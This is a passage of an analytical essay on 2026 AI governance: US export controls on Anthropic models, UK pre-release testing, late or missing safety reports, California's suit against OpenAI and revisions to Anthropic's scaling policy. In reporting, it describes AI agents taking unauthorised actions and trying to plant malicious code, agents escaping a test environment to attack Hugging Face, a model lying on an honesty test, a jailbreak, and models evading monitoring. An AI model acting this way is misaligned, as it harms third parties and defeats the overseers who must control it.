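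In 2026 the administration started to control access to the models themselves. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which begins with the statement that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI. Under the order, companies can offer their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and another law firm, Alston & Bird, points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to require developers to get a licence or advance clearance.

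### The June ban

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models it had just released. Fable 5 was a version of its newest model for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a smaller group of users. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

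Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the department's letter that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger seems to have been a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the problem and that the administration believed Anthropic had failed to take it seriously. The two explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak of Fable might give any customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for users of Mythos.

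Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the evidence on the same day. The company said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any trick. It said that testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would more or less stop new releases.

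Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge it. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

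### Choosing who may use new models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of "trusted partners". Quartz (2026) puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. All were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Four days later the department lifted its controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on general sale around the world. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring back the restrictions if the company broke these promises. Unlike the Seoul commitments, then, these safety promises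 come with a penalty. But Anthropic made them only to Washington, and a user in Paris or Nairobi has no standing to enforce them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the talks aimed to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. The government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, and it did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo described in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

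By mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations got early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously chosen for themselves. The White House described participation as voluntary, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's sources disagreed. The official may have been right about the law, but after the government shut down Anthropic's models in June, both companies had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

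In August officials met technology executives to agree on a security review for closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the administration then declined to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what standard the government was applying, or whether it applied the same one to each company.

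### British testers lose their early access

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners" as quickly as possible, but did not explain why British testers had to wait.

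The restriction to American users does not fully explain UK AISI's exclusion. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction and the institute still tested it. In those tests, with internet access on and some safeguards off, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. There is no evidence that these findings led to the exclusion, but they show why early access is useful. Testers who receive a model after its launch can still find problems, but the company can no longer fix them before anyone uses it.

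On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Asked to justify it, a senior American official began, "Because they're American companies". The official also said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners.

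The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished testing it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1 or had decided on its own. If it was following the request, it can try to blame Washington, but whether that works depends partly on the legal effect of a government instruction. By the time the request became public, the two companies had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies these as the models that the institute would not be able to test in advance.

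On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which had received no immediate comment from the president's representatives or either company. If the Telegraph was right, the policy ended 17 days after it became public, while the June ban had lasted 18 days. Allies could be relieved both times, but they had also learned how quickly the US government could change the terms.

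### How allies responded

Britain lobbied for an exemption in June. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes a source who gave Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request "zero chance". It also reports that the administration wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and had not meant to single out Britain or Europe. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban showed why the country needed more "sovereign AI capability", meaning AI that no foreign government could switch off.

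The official British response in September was much milder. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra. It added that no country could tackle the risks of AI alone. Officials privately feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Their public restraint is understandable, because UK AISI depends on models that companies lend it voluntarily, and an open quarrel could have led them to withhold more. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, was harsher, saying that an institute in this position "has no teeth".

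After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the export ban took it away within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September but did not get Mythos 5.1. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and a tripling of public investment in European models. The forum represents more than 3,000 companies, researchers and innovators, many of whom would benefit from the money.

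Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, took a more measured view in *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, a speech in London. She said that Europe has been "very polite lately" to its suppliers and partners, and that politeness is harmful when it means dependence. She wanted Europe to have enough computing capacity of its own that nobody could switch off a critical part, and a network of testers with "many eyes rather than one gatekeeper". But she did not want Europe to join the race for frontier models, and warned against exaggerating the danger of a cut-off, because a supplier with competitors has good reason not to cut customers off.

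Independence would be hard to achieve. RUSI mentions a new European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial group that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", but doubts that such efforts will bring real independence. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) also describes sovereign control as a complex problem, but says the June ban should change how Britain uses foreign AI in critical infrastructure.

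Most of these complaints are about supply. An account posted by the office of Rep. Liccardo, a member of Congress from California, says the June ban shook trust that the world could depend on America's best AI systems. That is different from trusting a company to publish its safety tests or halt a dangerous project. This difference complicates the fifth premise, that governments will withdraw their acceptance after a breach. A country that started building its own models in the summer of 2026 may have done so because of the ban, and might have made the same choice even if every American company had kept every safety promise.

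### A custodian's claim or ordinary export control

The United States fits the definition of a custodian mainly because of its conduct. It treated the models as dangerous, decided which organisations it could trust with them and insisted on examining new ones before its closest allies did. By keeping a list of trusted partners, it implied that it could itself be trusted to choose them. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

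Governments, however, often restrict exports such as jet engines without claiming to hold them on behalf of humanity. The June order relied on existing export rules. A Harvard Law Review essay identifies it as an "is informed" requirement, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. Officials justified their decisions by citing American interests. A Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) described the goal as keeping America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". The statement "Because they're American companies" is also about jurisdiction and would be true even if American agencies were bad at testing models.

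The June order, however, was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that the order stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. The government claimed this new power without accepting any new duty to the people it shut out.

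The first premise is therefore true of the United States only in a limited sense. The US government presents itself as the right authority to decide who may hold frontier models, but it doesn't claim to do so for anyone else's benefit. Its critics have fewer commitments to cite than critics of the nuclear-weapon states, who can point to Article VI and the thirteen steps of 2000. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to hold to account because they claimed to serve humanity and made specific promises.

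The American position could still change. Chatham House reports attempts at the G7 summit in June to negotiate a scheme giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. If this became a written agreement in which allies accepted American controls, Washington would owe them reliable access and shared test results in return. Countries outside the scheme would still have no promise to rely on.

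## Models released without the promised safety reports

Outsiders can easily spot a missing safety report, because anyone can check a company's website on the day it launches a model. Showing that the company broke its word, as the third premise requires, is harder. A critic has to find a clause that covers the model, work out when the report was due, and compare those terms with what the company published.

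### When a late report counts as a breach

The G7 code and the Seoul commitments, like the White House text, set no deadline for public reports on new models. It makes most sense to treat a report as due at launch, when people start using the model. But read literally, all three texts would let a company publish a year after launch and still keep its word, so a company that publishes three weeks late can always claim that it complied.

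Two other promises in the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, do have deadlines. Companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The first promise is hard to check because a company can assess risks in private, so a missing system card does not prove that it skipped the tests. The text also does not define deployment, which mattered when Google called a release "experimental".

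### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had accepted all three sets of promises by the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reporting by Nolan and Kahn and by TIME, and the campaign group PauseAI's timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, show that the safety information came out slowly.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public and published nothing about safety tests |
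| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Told TechCrunch that it had published no model card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Published a short model card, which did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Added a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations, and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
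| Late June | About 90 | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | 157 | Named some outside testers in a statement to TIME, and said UK AISI had received the model only after its release |

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, made the "experimental" defence. She said the company used such releases to put out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish the model card at the production launch. But Google had already offered this model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". None of the three promises makes an exception for experiments, and a product that anyone can use for free is a public release by any ordinary standard.

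Google would also struggle to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak for the White House commitments to apply, since it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn thought the commitments almost certainly covered the model.

The first model card ran to six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to every user. The document of 28 April gave results that users might have wanted earlier. It concluded that the model had improved significantly, though not yet dangerously,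 in areas that included hacking.

### Letter or spirit

PauseAI said that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment, and had explicitly violated paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders take part. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and repeated in August that it was fulfilling them.

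Google has the stronger argument on the literal wording of paragraph I. It says that it ran its own tests before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The paragraph commits companies to considering outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It also mentions evaluations by home governments, but Google's home government is American, so the clause gave UK AISI no clear right to see the model early.

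Paragraph VIII is more of a problem for Google, because a company breaks it by explaining nothing. In April, reporters asked whether the British or American government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. According to PauseAI, the reports Google published by June did not include this information either. Google could reply that paragraph VIII has no deadline, or that it calls for a general account of a company's methods and not a list of testers for each model. The second reply has some force, because the wording is loose. But Google explained very little by leaving a simple question about its best model unanswered for more than four months, and it was probably in breach until it answered TIME in August.

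UK AISI's late access is more serious than the unanswered question, although it is harder to match to a clause. Google told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo safety checks by UK AISI "as part of our development process". Most people would take that to mean checks before release, but the public was already using the model when UK AISI first saw it. Google might say that development continued until it launched the final version. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but it is unclear whether they saw the model any earlier.

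Safety reports at launch matter because launch is the one date that outsiders can see. If companies don't report then, the public has no obvious point at which to complain. A missing report may matter less because some of the danger from a powerful model arises while its developer uses it internally before launch, so a report tied to the launch date may come too late.

### Other late and missing reports

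OpenAI had already done something similar in February 2025, when it released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online. It published the safety report 22 days later, as long as Google took to produce its first model card. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. As with Google, the report was late on the sensible reading of the promises, though arguably not on the literal one.

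In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would publish no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks, and neither the White House text nor the Seoul text covers models that trail the frontier, so the defence works. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's danger threshold. As Kahn and Nolan point out, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. OpenAI broke no promise, but the public learned less about GPT-4.1 than it eventually did about Gemini. Each new flagship model also widens the exemption, because the models behind it fall out of scope, however dangerous they may be.

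xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among the seven companies that made promises at the White House in 2023, but it did sign the Seoul commitments. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME reported at the end of August that it had still published no safety report. The Seoul text again sets no deadline for one. The case against xAI is clearer on its safety framework, which did have a deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that xAI met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft consisting largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late.

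That fuller version included an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Unless the framework contained an exception for coding models, the release broke xAI's own rule. Gallagher argues that such an exception makes little sense anyway, because a coding model that acts on its own may be harder to control than a chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

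Google faced another accusation in February 2026, this time over its own framework, which requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material improvement in performance. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited the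 old model's evaluations. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

The accusations are overwhelmingly against American companies, partly because of who does the checking. All four companies in Gallagher's article are American. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group knew of other apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has its headquarters in London.

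Chinese companies also had fewer promises to break. Zhipu was the only one among the sixteen original signatories in Seoul, so it owed a safety framework by February 2025, as xAI did, and a public account of any frontier model it released. It could use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 defence for any model that trailed the best ones elsewhere. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen, so a missing report from either would be no breach unless the company had promised one elsewhere. A count of broken promises can therefore make the companies that promised most look worse than those that promised nothing.

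### How California made the promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce risks. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, explains that companies can choose whatever rules they like but must then follow them. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's RAISE Act works similarly, as does the European Union's code of practice for the companies that sign it.

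Under the Seoul commitments, a company that departed from its own framework risked only embarrassment, but under California's SB 53 it may now have broken the law. Companies still write these frameworks themselves, however, and have a reason to promise little in them. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than Anthropic's scaling policy, which remained voluntary, because it defines tiers of risk without tying any binding safeguards to them.

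Gallagher also doubts that the penalty would deter a company as valuable as OpenAI, then worth $730 billion, and notes that nobody independent checks whether companies follow their frameworks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended the law's light touch, arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to settle the best standards. He may be right about legislators, but that is not a reason to let companies alone judge whether they have complied.

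The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not met it. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged having no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, which makes it hard to assess the company's confidence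 that the model lacked it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It uses three tiers to describe how dangerous a model is. For loss of control, a second-tier model can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests. With a third-tier model, even close monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

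In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing models three times without publishing any of these tiers. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked for the restricted preview and that the public launch followed on 9 July. If California treated each release as one violation and imposed the maximum penalty each time, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

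OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements, but this understates the document's role. The document states that it is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of the California law, which requires companies to follow such frameworks.

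The framework's exact wording supports OpenAI better than its public reply did. In it, OpenAI commits to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. The framework has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one. OpenAI also warned that most of its loss-of-control tiers were exploratory and might change.

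The missing assessment for loss of control is harder to excuse. The framework lists loss of control among the risks OpenAI currently estimates, and promises details at launch. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of this risk, so OpenAI's work under that document can't replace the missing one. The timing was also bad, because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Unless OpenAI published the missing details somewhere else, it probably broke its own framework. Whether it also broke the law depends on how much a court would let it excuse with words like "practicable".

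### What the state did next

California acted against OpenAI in the following months, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August. That same month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced the subpoena and continued monitoring of the wider industry's compliance with state law.

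On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not yet had a chance to answer these allegations in court. In Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified.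 He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

California does not appear to have brought a case over the missing risk tiers. Its lawsuit against OpenAI may still matter more for voluntary promises than a fine under SB 53 would. If a court accepts that a company deceived the public by giving safety assurances it did not keep, other public promises could become enforceable too, including ones no AI law covers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost it far more than $1 million.

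### Scoring the companies

Journalists and campaigners picked most of these cases, so the cases show that companies break promises but not how often. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a more systematic attempt to measure compliance. It scores companies' publicly known actions against a rubric based on the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which was not one of the original seven companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

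The study attributes some of the uncertainty to the promises themselves. Their wording is often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did or report it to the public. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little, or that it did the work without disclosing it. This distinction matters for promises to test models or protect them from theft, but not for promises to publish, because undisclosed work doesn't fulfill them.

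According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that few outsiders had assessed compliance and it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked. Publishing a framework was only the first thing that signatories of the Seoul commitments promised. By this measure, xAI would count as a success from August 2025, a week before it released a coding model that failed the company's own honesty threshold.

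The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first overall and led in five of the six areas, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on threats to humanity's survival.

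The index helps show which companies are more careful, but it measures good practice more than promise-keeping. A company that promised nothing and published nothing would score badly without breaking its word, and one that published excellent reports a month after every launch might lose very few marks. The White House study measures broken promises more directly, but an average can hide an important one. OpenAI's 83% score appeared in August 2025, the same year the company published one safety report 22 days late and declined to write another.

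## Safety policies that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The nuclear-weapon states tried to do this at the 2026 review conference, but they needed the consent of every other member and did not get it. An AI company usually needs only its board's consent. Whether scaling policies meet the third premise, that someone breaks the promises, therefore depends on when changing a promise counts as breaking it.

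### Breaches, revisions and the right to change

A company that changes a promise before acting against it has revised the promise rather than broken it, but some revisions are much fairer than others to people who believed the old promise.

| Case | What the company does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Acts against a promise still in force | The conduct contradicts the version that applied on that day |
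| Open revision | Changes the promise before acting and tells people plainly | The company names what it removed and explains why, well before it has a model that the old rule would have held back |
| Quiet revision | Changes the promise before acting but makes the change hard to notice | The change sits in a footnote or the company calls it minor, often shortly before a release |
| Reserved right | Uses a clause that always let it change or suspend the promise | The clause was there when people began to rely on the promise, and the company did not play it down |

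The Seoul signatories promised to give notice and reasons when their approaches evolve. The timing of a change can suggest whether a company changed its mind about a rule or found that its next model would break the rule. Reliance is the hardest to check, because it requires finding out who acted differently because of the promise. Non-nuclear states, for example, gave up the right to nuclear weapons. The closest equivalents for AI safety policies are an engineer who took a job because of a company's policy, or an official who put off regulation because companies seemed to be restraining themselves.

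### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says it was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each to a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, intending to fill them in later. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

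Anthropic's staff defended this promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. He pointed out that the commitment was in bold type on the second page.

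Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024, version 2.0 made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This wider exception was public, but Williams and Freund, who call it an "escape clause", note that it was in a footnote.

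Anthropic has also committed minor breaches of the policy, which it reported itself in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). In the first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin it had promised. Version 2.0 then allowed six months between tests instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Correcting a bad rule after a year's experience is reasonable, but a company that relaxes rules it has just failed to meet will improve its record without having to change its conduct.

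A more important change came on 31 March 2025, when version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. Hubinger had told the critic that Anthropic was committed to setting the conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the decision and the reason for it, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. But in the 31 March entry of its web log, the company described the update as minor and mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Less than two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3. The reason is plausible, but given the partial notice and the timing, this is probably the closest thing to a quiet revision in the policy's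 history.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to keep out. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

The change concerned insiders, employees or others with access who might steal a model. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most capable people working for, or under pressure from, a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The company called this a minor revision to a footnote.

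Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to that. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, the company was more worried about a model sabotaging its work from the inside than about theft.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a thief who posts a stolen model online also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that this is unlikely. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the release would have been a breach without the revision, because that depends on whether its security would have stopped such an insider. But Anthropic announced the change only days before the rule was going to matter, and it would have had little need to hurry if it had been confident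 of meeting the old standard.

Some people seem to have relied on the stronger version. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him at events and in conversation that they were aiming to withstand state-backed hacking and were ready to pause if they could not.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such sentence.

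| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Automated AI research | The first threshold is a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job; Anthropic must then explain how it has reduced the risks | The only threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one; Anthropic only recommends such a case to the industry |
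| Theft by a state's hackers | Anthropic must protect its models at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends this protection to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic now separates the safety measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

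An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic will delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs. It also promises a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard that a competitor uses at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

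Neither promise of delay covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may well be the most likely situation. "Highly capable" here refers only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, so a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make biological weapons does not qualify. For that danger, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 regardless of what others do.

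The change to the research threshold deserves more suspicion than it has received. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old threshold, which concerned replacing an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later its revised policy dropped that threshold. Although Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the old policy would have required, the revision still removed a real danger that the company would breach that policy.

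### Risk reports and the roadmap

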